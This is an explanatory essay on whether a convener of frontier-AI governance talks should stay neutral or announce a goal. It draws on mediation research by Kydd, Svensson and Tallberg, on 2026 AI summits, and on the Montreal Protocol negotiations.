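# Should a Convening Body for Frontier AI Be Neutral or Take a Position on Outcomes?

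## What a convening body does and what neutrality can mean

A convening body, or convener, is the state, organisation or group that calls a meeting, issues the invitations and sets the terms of the discussion. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), it mostly invites governments and developers, the companies and laboratories that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). No authority can require them all to attend, so someone has to invite them, and must first decide whether to state a goal or act as a neutral facilitator. A convener with a stated goal announces beforehand a result that it wants the meeting to reach, while a neutral facilitator runs the process without saying which result it wants.

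Two British initiatives of late 2026 differ in how far the convener specified the outcome in advance. In September King Charles III brought leading figures from the AI sector to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could jointly support a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, then ran confidential talks and published the principles on 4 December. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. In the same week Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety from the November 2027 summit of the G20, the group of major economies. About a year before the summit, he had already chosen four safeguards for the compact, including independent assessment of how developers manage risk, according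 to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

By the end of 2026, the number of bodies convening talks on AI had grown. The United Nations (UN) runs a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states, alongside a scientific panel. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley in England in 2023, are hosted by a different government each time, and in November 2026 France gathered states and developers for the Paris Declaration, officially a "Call". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes several more: the G7 leaders, who met AI executives over lunch in June; the AI for Good Global Commission, in which the UN's telecommunications agency pairs heads of state with company executives; Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI; and the World AI Cooperation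 Organization, which China is building up in Shanghai. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, maintains a recommendation on AI from 2019.

### The powers of a convener

Several parties often share the work of convening. The host is the government that stages a summit and, in the AI summit series, also sets its theme. The chair is the person or delegation that presides over negotiations and often controls the draft text. The secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares meetings and keeps records. Any of them may act under a mandate, the written decision that sets out what a body may and may not do. The political scientists Blavoukos and Bourantonis point out that the chair may be either a third party with no direct stake or one of the negotiating parties.

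A convening body's first task is to invite participants. France chose which companies met the G7 leaders at Évian, and Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, objected to a meeting of heads of state and technology executives "with the rest of the world looking on". The UN cannot choose among states for its Global Dialogue, which is open to every member.

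*Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg 2006) lists what chairs usually control: the sequence and frequency of sessions, the format (everyone together, small groups or pairs), the right to speak, and the summary of results. States give chairs these powers because, with many delegations and many linked issues, an agenda that anyone can add to becomes too crowded to negotiate. Tallberg does not regard ordering the agenda as neutral, because it advances some issues at the expense of others.

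Choosing the evidence attracts less notice. A convener decides which experts speak and whose report delegates have in front of them when they begin. Delegations could gather the technical knowledge themselves, but that takes resources, so they rely on the secretariat. According to Tallberg, secretariats have their own preferences, normally the ideals of the organisation they serve. With frontier AI, the convener's choice is also limited because developers hold much of the evidence about their own models, and the convener can choose only from what they release.

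Whoever writes the draft has a larger advantage. A chair can replace competing proposals with a single negotiating text, and delegates then argue about amendments to it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. More than 2,000 delegates took part in the first, in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint text before the summit opened. South Korea, the next host, drafted the 2024 document after consulting other governments. A chair can also show a modest preference about the result. According to one unnamed official cited by Natorski, the South Korean chair of the OECD talks steered the debates towards a framework that the United States could accept.

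The chair also announces when agreement exists. Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no participant formally objects. Tallberg reasons that a chair has less room to steer under this rule than under majority voting, because the text must satisfy every party. Some AI declarations rely on signatures instead, so no single government can block the text, and those who dislike it can decline to sign. More than 60 countries endorsed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

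Finally, reporting determines how much outsiders learn. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, an expert dialogue at the Brookings Institution, publishes what participants said without naming them. When the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, negotiated its AI convention, the United States did not want states' positions made public. Natorski writes that, at the United States' request, governments conducted the most sensitive stage in private, without observers. Such secrecy may keep a reluctant party in the negotiations, but it leaves outsiders without a record they can check.

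### Neutral about the process, neutral about the outcome

*The ethics of neutrality in international mediation* (2025) starts from the conventional definition of neutrality in writing on mediation, which is the absence of bias and an equal distance from the parties. This definition conflates two kinds of neutrality. Process neutrality means treating participants equally in invitations, speaking time, access to drafts and decision rules. Outcome neutrality means having no declared preference among the results the participants might agree on.

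A convener can be neutral about who takes part but not about outcomes, or the other way round. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), every government had an equal seat at the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026. Yet Secretary-General António Guterres urged at the opening, among other things, that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The G7 lunch at Évian was closer to the reverse, since France picked the guests but the subject was simply regulation, networks and infrastructure.

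Under the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), a mediator should treat all actors fairly and have no material interest in the outcome, but impartiality "is not synonymous with neutrality". A UN mediator typically has to uphold certain universal principles and should be open about them, which may mean telling the parties. The guidance also advises a mediator who cannot stay balanced to hand over to someone else. It deals mainly with conflicts in which the parties must consent to the mediator, whereas an AI summit has looser rules. A host government with its own AI companies can hardly claim to have no material interest in the outcome.

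Outcome neutrality, as defined here, concerns only what a convener declares, so a neutral convener may still want a particular outcome. In Tallberg's theory, chairs are opportunists who use private information and control of procedure to pull a deal towards the result they prefer, and they can do this without declaring a preference. If a convener declares its goal, guests can allow for it, though some may decide not to come.

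### Four degrees of taking a position

A convener may name a topic, a principle, a capability to build, or a result. For each, the table gives an invented sentence that could appear in an invitation letter.

| What the convener names | Sentence from an invitation letter (invented) | What a guest concedes by coming |
|---|---|---|
| A topic | "We invite you to spend two days discussing the safety of frontier AI." | The subject deserves a meeting. |
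| A principle | "We invite you to discuss how humans can remain in control of frontier AI." | Humans should remain in control. |
| A capability to build | "We invite you to help set up a centre where independent experts test frontier models." | Shared testing is worth having; the consequences of a bad test stay open. |
| A result | "We invite you to negotiate a ban on releasing frontier models that have not passed an independent test." | A ban is a fit subject for negotiation. |

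The Dumfries House meetings produced only a set of ten principles, one of which is that humans must always control the technology, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Wording like this is easy to support because it leaves open who checks that humans are in control and what happens when they aren't. Building a capability for measurement takes more money, staff and access to models, but governments and developers who disagree about regulation may still both want good measurements. Finlay counts the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which national testing institutes cooperate, among the most tangible products of the AI summits.

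A convening body demands the most of its participants when it names the outcome it wants. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a public call for mandatory safety testing of advanced models before deployment, and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 political leaders behind the call, with the United States, China, Britain and France missing. It is unclear from the list alone whether the demand kept those four away, since they might also have declined a softer text.

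Real cases do not always fit one row. Burnham has named an agreement and a date, which is a result, but some of his safeguards, such as AI that benefits the public, are principles that negotiators would still have to turn into duties. Even naming only a topic is not entirely neutral, because a meeting on "safety" suits different guests from one on "access".

### Participation, trust and outcome

Conveners can be compared on three measures. The first is participation, meaning who took part and who stayed away. A head count is weak evidence, because a meeting on frontier AI can attract a hundred governments and still miss the two that matter most. The rank of delegates is better evidence. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the UN Global Dialogue. It sent its Treasury secretary to the Paris meeting in November, according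 to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The UN's advice to mediators adds a test of "sufficient consent", under which a mediator who starts with only some of the parties should ask whether those left outside could derail the process.

Trust is the participants' belief that the convener will treat them fairly and be careful with what they tell it. Nobody can observe it directly. The best sign of trust is that a participant discloses something it had reason to hold back, as when a delegation privately tells the chair how much it could concede, or a developer opens an unreleased model to outside testers. Participants also show trust when they leave the drafting to the convener or come back for the next meeting. Public complaints of bias are evidence against trust.

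An outcome includes both what participants agreed to and what they then did. Signatures are evidence only of agreement, and attendance is not evidence of either. The US Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, but the Canadian prime minister's office did not list the United States among the signatories, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Judging what participants did afterwards requires commitments that someone can check, such as published test results or incident reports. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but they share no benchmark. All nine could therefore claim to have kept a promise to set thresholds, but an outsider still could not compare them.

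These measures can move in different directions. The Global Partnership on AI, which 14 states and the European Union launched in 2020, grew to 29 members. Natorski reports that its operations nevertheless suffered from the dominance of France and Canada, budgetary uncertainty and an unclear mandate, and in 2024 the partnership tied itself more closely to the OECD. The success rates of neutral facilitators and conveners with a goal are also not comparable if governments take their easier disputes to one and their harder disputes to the other.

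### Why frontier AI makes the choice hard

Very few states and developers matter in frontier AI. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. A convener that loses either state loses much of the field it is meant to cover, so Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) makes the British plan conditional on both taking part. There are also few leading developers, and each has reason to refuse a limit that a rival ignores. These conditions favour a convener that drives no one away. But small numbers also help a convener with a goal, because it needs only a handful of signatures and can bargain over a specific text with each signatory.

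A convener rarely has both leverage over the participants and distance from their rivalry. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI, quoted by WSOC-TV, attributes the king's ability to bring developers together partly to royal glamour and partly to Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China. That position also leaves Britain with less to offer or withhold. The United States or China could back a goal with chips, markets or access to models, but each has a direct stake in the result and knows that the other does too.

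A convener's neutrality can also affect whether developers share commercial secrets. Participants in the Brookings forum in July 2026 said they could see little of how frontier laboratories manage risk internally beyond published safety frameworks and model cards (short public descriptions of a model). A convener needs this information, but a developer has good reason to keep it from one that has already called for a ban. The developer risks less by talking to a neutral facilitator, though it may also see less point in doing so if nothing is likely to follow.

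Governments and companies do not agree on the risks of AI, the safeguards or who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Before the UN Global Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help in acquiring the skills and infrastructure to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. If a convener names safety as its goal, many governments will think it has set aside their main concern. If it names capacity-building, it will disappoint the participants who came to discuss safety. Even if it names neither, it still has to choose a topic for the first session.

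## What research on mediators and chairs says about neutrality

Political scientists have studied neutrality mainly in wartime mediators and in the chairs of negotiations among many governments. Writers on mediation usually call a mediator biased when it favors the terms one party wants. A convener with a stated goal is not necessarily biased in this sense, because it can want a result without wanting either side to win. In practice, though, a stated goal often favors one side. If a convener announced that it wanted to cap the computing power used to train AI models, the developers furthest ahead would suspect it of helping those behind them, whatever its motive.

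### What each kind of convener can offer

The first argument for a neutral facilitator is that governments have less reason to refuse its invitation, because accepting concedes so little. But disputants may not insist on perfect neutrality. In *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper on how disputants choose a mediator, the parties accept a biased one as long as the bias is not too strong.

Negotiators may also tell a neutral facilitator more than they tell each other. They hide how far they could give way from their rivals, because a rival who knew would ask for exactly that much. If they confide in a facilitator, it may discover that two positions overlap even though both delegations deny it in public. Neutrality can also help after the meeting. If the participants settled the text themselves, a government that later wants to drop it can't easily tell its parliament that the convener imposed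 it.

A convener with a goal gives delegates something definite to prepare for. It can set a deadline for the goal, as the governments behind the landmine ban did, and it can hold out against a weak text. Suppose five governments are discussing a list of four safeguards for frontier AI. One would accept only the first safeguard, two would accept the first three, and two would accept all four. Under a consensus rule, a facilitator that presses for nothing will probably end up with one safeguard and five signatures. A convener that has announced a goal of three safeguards can open the text for signature and collect four signatures. Which result is better depends on whether the leading developers are based in the country that didn't sign. If they are, three safeguards without that country may cover less frontier AI than one safeguard with it.

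Critics object that neutrality favours whoever gains from the lack of an agreement. A developer with a lead keeps it while the talks drag on, and under a consensus rule a government that wants no limits only has to keep objecting. A facilitator that treats this government like the others is, in effect, helping it. Research on civil wars gives the objection some support. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, observes that a mediator who is even-handed between a government and a weaker rebel group risks undermining the rebels, while one who tries to strengthen them looks partisan. In Sri Lanka, for example, Norway supported the peace organisation of the rebel Tamil Tigers, and the Sinhalese majority came to regard Norway as partial.

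Defenders of neutrality can reply that a facilitator can discourage delay without choosing a result, by setting a closing date, publishing a record of objections, or letting willing participants go ahead without the rest. They can add that a government that gains from deadlock can still refuse to attend when the convener has a stated goal, and then the convener does not even learn its terms. This reply is persuasive where the facilitator can set such rules before the talks begin, but much weaker where the government that wants delay can veto them.

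### When a party believes a warning

These arguments assume that participants believe what the convener tells them. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) asks when they should, and begins with examples from two wars. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, Argentina's leader, that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false.

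In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest proposals. Kydd attributes Milošević's acceptance to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia. He also cites a scholar who disagrees, arguing that Russia no longer sided with Milošević by then and that the threat of invasion was unimportant.

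To explain the pattern, Kydd builds a game of "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send. Two parties bargain over how to divide something. Party A prefers the present division to a fight. Party B may prefer to fight, and A does not know whether it does. The game has five steps:

1. Chance sets B's cost of fighting, and B learns it.
2. The mediator receives evidence about that cost, which is more often right than wrong.
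3. The mediator reports to A, truthfully or not.
4. A offers B a share.
5. B accepts the offer or fights, and a fight costs both parties and the mediator something.

If A believes that B is too weak to fight, A offers less, and a smaller offer raises the chance that B will fight. An honest report that B is weak therefore makes conflict more likely. A mediator that cares only about preventing conflict will report that B is strong, regardless of the evidence. A can predict this, so it ignores the report.

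A simplified version with invented numbers shows the loss. Party A can insist on its own terms or offer a compromise, which B always accepts and which is worth 6 to A. Insisting is worth 10 to A if B yields and 0 if B walks out and the talks collapse. B will walk out with probability 0.3, so insisting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. That is more than 6, so A insists, and the talks collapse 30% of the time.

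Now suppose a convener finds out whether B would leave. A convener that shares A's interests warns A only when the warning is true. A then compromises in the 30% of cases where B would have left and insists in the other 70%. A's average rises to 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8, and the talks never collapse. A convener that only wants a deal always says B will leave, so A learns nothing and goes back to insisting.

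| What the convener wants | When it warns A that B will walk | A's average result | How often talks collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as A | Only when it is true | 8.8 | Never |
| Any deal | Always | 7 | 30% |
| The same as B | Always | 7 | 30% |
| Nothing, not even a deal | It has no motive to lie | 8.8 if it is honest | Never if it is honest |

The row for a convener that wants any deal assumes that the convener is slightly unsure whether B will yield. If it were certain, it could tell A that B would yield without endangering the deal. But conveners are rarely certain, and a false warning that B will stand firm carries no risk of collapse if A believes it. Suppose the convener's information is wrong one time in twenty. A convener on A's side still raises A's average to about 8.6, and talks collapse in 1.5% of cases. To be honest, a convener has to accept that small risk to get A a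 better result, and one with no sympathy for A won't. In Kydd's equations, the mediator needs less bias as its information improves. Its bias can also be too strong, because a mediator that dislikes concessions by A more than A does would tell A to stand firm when A should give way.

The last row of the table describes someone who is indifferent to everything and so has no reason to mislead. Kydd's unbiased mediator is different, because it does not care how the parties divide the prize but still wants to avoid a fight. Few conveners are indifferent to everything. A government that has brought ministers and reporters to a summit, for example, wants something to announce at the end. An indifferent convener would also have little reason to find out whether B is bluffing.

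The model casts doubt on the idea that neutrality produces candour. If A and B know that the convener will pass on what they tell it, each has the same reason to bluff to the convener as to its opponent. The convener has to get useful information elsewhere, such as from research, third parties or an intelligence service. Kydd suspects that good mediators are rare because a friend of A seldom knows much about B. Haig's long association with British officials let him judge British intentions, but it also made him useless to Argentina.

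The model predicts that a biased mediator can get its own friend to make concessions. Kydd finds support in political scientist Christopher Gelpi's study of mediation in crises between 1918 and 1988. The state challenging the existing order did worse in those crises if it was the mediator's ally. But many of the mediators were great powers, and Kydd concedes that they may have used rewards and threats. The study is therefore better evidence that mediators can get concessions from their friends than that they do so by being believed.

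### When a party believes a reassurance

Conveners also reassure each party that the other will keep its word, and a partisan does this badly. Kydd's *The Honest Broker* (2005), the working version of an article published in 2006, sets up a second game in which two parties each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a party that cooperates while the other defects gets less than 0. A party is trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The mediator has some evidence about whether each party is trustworthy, perhaps from its past behaviour, and speaks to each in private.

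If the game is played once, the only mediator that can be honest with both parties is one that prefers no cooperation to seeing either side exploit the other, which Kydd calls exploitation aversion. A mediator that favors one side fails because it is glad when the other side lowers its guard, and one that wants only cooperation fails because it vouches for everyone.

Another invented example shows why. Suppose A will make and keep a promise to slow down its AI development if the convener vouches for B, and will otherwise promise nothing. The convener gains 1 if both A and B keep their promises and 0 if nobody promises anything. If it also gets 0 when B cheats, it loses nothing by vouching for B, so A learns nothing from its word. If it loses 1 when B cheats, it will vouch for B only when it thinks B is more likely than not to keep its promise. A convener that favoured B would gain even if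 B cheated, so it would vouch for B regardless.

According to Kydd, exploitation aversion in a peace negotiation comes from moderate preferences, meaning that the mediator prefers the proposed deal to a complete victory for either party. The mediator must also be able to tolerate failure, because one that dreads a return to war will say anything to prevent it. The mediator Kydd finds credible therefore does have a view of the outcome, which lies between the parties' views.

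The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they define bias differently. In the first, an unbiased mediator has no preference about the terms. In the second, an unbiased mediator objects to exploitation by either side, which is why Kydd can conclude that unbiased mediators build trust best. A convener that cares only about reaching agreement fails in both models.

George Mitchell, the American senator who mediated in Northern Ireland in the 1990s, promised the parties that he would be fair and that his only interest was to be helpful. But two Unionist parties walked out at first because they thought he leaned towards the other side. Kydd points out that the promise had a weakness even if the parties believed it, because a mediator who wants only to settle the conflict might vouch for people he doubts.

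A mediator that is moderately biased, or that doesn't care who exploits whom, may still be honest if it would lose all future work after vouching for a party that then cheats. Kydd suggests that the UN's long-term mediators and the Scandinavian states could have such a reputation to protect. President Clinton, by contrast, stood to gain enormously from a settlement between Israel and the Palestinians at Camp David in 2000 and could hardly expect another chance like it. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that deception is riskier for democratic governments because their press is more likely to uncover it.

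Disputants may not enforce this discipline. In *Who Mediates?*, Bercovitch and Schneider (2000) studied how many mediation mandates different actors received between 1950 and 1990, and their results contradicted the claim that effective mediators receive more mandates. Effectiveness isn't the same as honesty, but if disputants pay little attention to a mediator's results, they may not remember a misleading assurance either.

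### The record of peace agreements

The main statistical evidence in favour of biased mediators comes from civil wars. In *Who Brings Which Peace?*, Svensson (2009) compared the contents of 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. He expected neutral mediators, who come mainly to end the war, to hurry the parties into a poorer deal. He expected biased mediators to insist on guarantees for the side they favour, or to use their influence over that side to obtain costly concessions. He found that processes with a biased mediator were indeed more likely to produce power sharing, security guarantees from third parties and provisions on justice. Scholars generally consider such terms good for democracy and lasting peace.

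Svensson's comparison of biased and neutral mediators is less clear-cut than the labels suggest. He identifies a mediator's bias from its past support for one side, not from any aim it declared. He also counts mediation as biased if any one of several mediators was biased, so his results for biased mediation include the work of neutral mediators who worked alongside partisans. He thinks such mixed teams may be particularly effective.

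It also matters which side the mediator favours. In earlier work covering 1989 to 2003, Svensson found that mediators with ties to the government were especially good at securing settlements. He argues that a government fears what rebels will do with the recognition and power a deal gives them, and that rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator friendly to the government. Mediators with ties to the rebels more often produced political power sharing and outside security guarantees, while those with ties to the government more often produced regional power sharing and amnesties for the government's side. An amnesty may help a settlement last, but it also lets people who committed abuses go free, so judgments about the quality of a settlement depend on what one wants it to achieve.

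According to a critique published by E-International Relations, scholars who favour biased mediation measure its success almost solely by the deals it produces. The objection has merit, because a power-sharing clause is a promise, and the clauses in 124 agreements cannot show how many governments went on to share power.

The comparison may also suffer from a selection effect, the distortion that arises when one kind of mediator gets the harder disputes. Suppose neutral mediators settle 30% of hard disputes and 80% of easy ones, while biased mediators settle 20% and 70%. If the neutral mediators get 80 hard disputes and 20 easy ones, and the biased mediators get 20 hard and 80 easy, the neutral mediators settle 40 disputes out of 100 and the biased ones settle 60, even though the neutral mediators are better at both kinds.

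Real mediators and disputants choose each other in ways that could produce such a result. Fey and Ramsay cite a count in which only 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996 had any mediation. According to a report on Svensson's research project, the parties to civil wars accept mediation only in the most costly conflicts. Selection has the opposite effect on the figures for mediators from within the country. They improve the chance of a settlement, but Svensson finds that they tend to take on the easiest cases.

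Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. His argument depends on the claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. The two claims could fit together because a state with a stake in a war has more reason to get involved than a state without one. If Beber is right, the mediators researchers observe are a poor sample of those who could have served.

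Beber supports his claim about bias with qualitative evidence, so his study can't be set against the 124 agreements as a second count. He also asks who can resolve a dispute, while Svensson compares the terms of agreements. A set of agreements leaves out talks that ended without a deal. If neutral mediators sometimes obtained a thin agreement where a partisan would have obtained none, the thin agreement would lower the neutral average and the partisan's failure would not appear. The 2009 study is good evidence that agreements reached with biased mediators contain more, but weaker evidence that replacing a neutral mediator with a biased one would have improved any particular agreement.

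### The chair's two uses of power

Chairs of multilateral talks resemble the conveners of AI meetings more than war mediators do, because chairs deal with many parties at once and often come from one of them. Tallberg's theory of the chair, like the argument about candour, starts from the problem that governments conceal what they really want to get a better bargain. When they all do this, talks can fail even though an acceptable deal exists. Governments accept a powerful chair because it can help them find that deal.

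Tallberg argues in *Formal leadership* (2009) that a chair that helps the parties find a deal can also influence who gains more from it. Suppose every delegation would accept either of two texts but won't admit it, and only the chair knows this, from private conversations. By drafting one of the two, the chair rescues the talks and also decides who gains more from them. The delegations may still be better off than without a chair, so evidence that a chair skewed the result does not by itself show that it did harm.

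Tallberg applied the theory to two presidencies of the European Union, Germany's and that of France, which chaired the treaty negotiations of 2000. EU governments negotiate with one another constantly and take turns in the chair. A government that loses from one presidency's choices can therefore expect to chair later, while an AI developer or a small state at a summit can't expect that.

By custom, a chair should be impartial and put its national interests aside. If Tallberg is right about chairs' motives, this norm restrains chairs without changing what they want. A chair can favour its own result only as far as delegations do not notice or do not mind. For Blavoukos and Bourantonis, how far it can go also depends on its mandate, its resources and the decision rules. Having to appear impartial may also lead a chair to hide its preferences, which makes it harder for participants to allow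 for them. Delegations that discover a hidden preference may stop cooperating, as happened to the Danish presidency at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009.

### From two-party wars to talks among states and firms

In Kydd's first model, both sides expect to suffer more if bargaining fails, as is usually the case in a war. When talks on frontier AI fail, the developers go on building models, and those in the lead may prefer this to any limit on offer. If they do, a warning that the other side will walk out gives them no reason to concede, however much they trust the mediator.

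A peace deal between two enemies needs both of them, but a declaration on AI can go ahead with whoever is willing to sign. A convener with a stated goal can therefore lose several participants and still have an agreement. This makes stating a goal less risky than the mediation studies imply, unless the participants who leave are the ones the agreement was meant to restrain.

Partisanship is harder to use in a large meeting. One side of a dispute can believe a mediator close to it, but a convener close to Washington is distant from Beijing and perhaps from most other capitals. The convener also speaks to all of them at once, while the mediator in Kydd's trust game speaks to each side in private. Several conveners, each close to different governments, could divide the work. Svensson gives a similar example of a neutral state recruiting a more powerful, biased mediator: in the late 1980s, Sweden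 mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization and helped draw Washington into the peace process.

Kydd mentions in passing that a mediator could share one party's interests on one issue and the other party's on another. A convener of AI talks could, for example, support developers on protecting trade secrets and poorer countries on access to computing power. Neither group would then have a simple reason to distrust it, though each might ignore what it said on the issue where it supported the other.

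The trust game applies better to frontier AI. States and developers considering whether to hold back a model or open it to inspection worry that a rival will promise to do the same and then cheat. A convener that wants to reassure them should prefer no agreement to one that a participant could exploit. A summit host that needs a declaration before the closing press conference has the opposite incentive. The convener also needs its own evidence, and it can't credibly vouch for a developer whose models nobody outside the company has tested.

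AI firms have no close counterpart in the studies of war mediation. A government can legally compel the developers on its territory, so if a company promises restraint at a summit, its government may later order it to do the opposite. Svensson lists the ability to "deliver" the favoured side among the strengths of biased mediators. In AI, the states best able to deliver developers are those where the developers are based, and rival governments have the most reason to distrust those states.

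Researchers cannot yet repeat the comparison of 124 agreements with AI meetings, because only a handful of large ones have taken place. Each had a different host, agenda and set of models on the market, and governments chose the hosts for reasons connected with the results they expected. The reputation argument is easier to apply. A government that hosts one AI summit and then hands the series to another country has little future work to lose, like Clinton at Camp David, while a permanent secretariat has more to lose because it has to face the same delegations the following year.

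## Ozone and landmine talks, where the convener named the goal first

In April 1987 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), told governments he wanted the world to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Both named a result that many governments still opposed. Every state eventually joined the ozone treaty. The landmine treaty is stricter, but the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined it.

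### Tolba's goal and Tolba's text

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were eroding the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Governments had signed a general convention in Vienna in 1985, and in December 1986 they began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty to limit CFCs. Tolba did not personally take part in the first two rounds. In *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, a confidential State Department memo, Negroponte (1987) reminded the acting US secretary of state that he had urged Tolba in February to take an active role. The United States already favoured a freeze followed by cuts to near zero, so the convener's goal was close to one party's position from the start.

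Tolba feared that delegates would use disagreement among researchers as an excuse for doing nothing, so three weeks before the Geneva round UNEP brought the main ozone modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany. Each ran a separate model on the same nine scenarios of CFC control, and the results were very similar. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), Tolba then told delegates that they could no longer oppose regulation on the ground that scientists disagreed. Japan complained that nobody had invited it to Würzburg, and representatives of the European CFC industry questioned the growth rates in the scenarios. The industry's objection was fair, but it did not account for the agreement between the models.

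Tolba took over the Geneva talks on control measures from the regular chair, the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang. He met privately with heads of delegation from the United States, Britain, Denmark, Belgium, Canada, Norway, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Commission, then issued his own text, which none of them formally accepted. Negroponte reported that Canada and the Nordic countries, among others, thought it might be too weak, while the European Community, the Soviet Union and Japan thought it might be too strong. The table compares Tolba's goal with the two drafts that followed, with timing in years from the protocol's entry into force.

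| Step | Tolba's stated goal, April 1987 | His text after consultations, April 1987 | Draft with his figures, July 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 1986 levels | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Cut of 20% | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Cut of 50% | Between 6 and 8 years | 6 years if a majority agrees, or 8 years unless two-thirds object | 8 or 10 years, unless two-thirds object |
| End of production | 12 years | Left to later votes | Left to later votes |

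The April text offered two versions of the 50% cut, which differed mainly in whether supporters or opponents had to collect votes. If the protocol had 30 parties, 15 governments could stop the cut under the first version by not voting for it. Under the second, the cut would happen unless 20 governments voted against it. The July draft kept only the second version and added that the objectors must represent at least half of world consumption. A footnote in UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) records that Tolba inserted all the figures after informal consultations in Brussels, while the lawyers prepared only the structure.

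Tolba cannot take credit for all of this movement. Lang had circulated his own draft at the end of the February round, and the European Community's representative said the draft had helped the Community rethink its position. The Community came to Geneva already willing to accept a freeze and a 20% cut. It had offered no figure for any further cut, so Tolba probably had the most influence on the step from 20% to 50%, though the United States was pushing in the same direction.

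The delegations trusted Tolba enough to leave the drafting to him. They asked him to chair the Brussels consultations and let him fill in the numbers. Governments outside the small group had more to complain about. Ghana's representative pointed out how few experts from developing countries were taking part. Colombia approved the report only with reservations because the organisers had not translated the working papers into Spanish. These were failures of process neutrality that a convener with no goal could also have committed. Tolba promised to improve translation and attendance.

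On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the protocol in Montreal. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, though Tolba had asked for a complete phase-out by 2000.

### From 24 signatures to every state

The signatories had reason to worry about countries that stayed out, because a factory could move abroad and ship its CFCs back. The US delegate in Geneva wanted a protocol that would make it unprofitable for a country to refuse its share of responsibility, and the European Community proposed a ban on CFC imports from non-parties. The July draft applied the idea in stages:

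1. Within about a year of entry into force, parties would stop importing the chemicals themselves from non-parties.
2. Within about four years, they would ban or restrict imports of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators.
3. Later they would decide whether they could also restrict goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them.

A non-party could keep trading for two or three years if it obeyed the limits and supplied data to prove it. The penalty was therefore aimed more at governments that kept producing freely than at those that were merely slow to ratify.

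Such a penalty grows as more countries join. Suppose a country outside the treaty exports the same number of refrigerators to each of ten other countries. It stands to lose a fifth of its sales if two of them join, and four-fifths if eight do. Manufacturers in member countries also benefit, because rivals outside the treaty can no longer undersell them at home with products that use the cheaper chemical.

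Poorer countries needed more than a threat. Argentina argued in Geneva that industrialised countries had caused more than 80% of the pollution and that equity should come first. The July draft let countries with very low consumption delay their cuts by five or ten years. In London in 1990, negotiators extended the list of controlled chemicals and planned a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes (Los Angeles Times, 1990). China and India, both absent from the Geneva round, joined in 1991 and 1992. The fund and the trade limits arrived at almost the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

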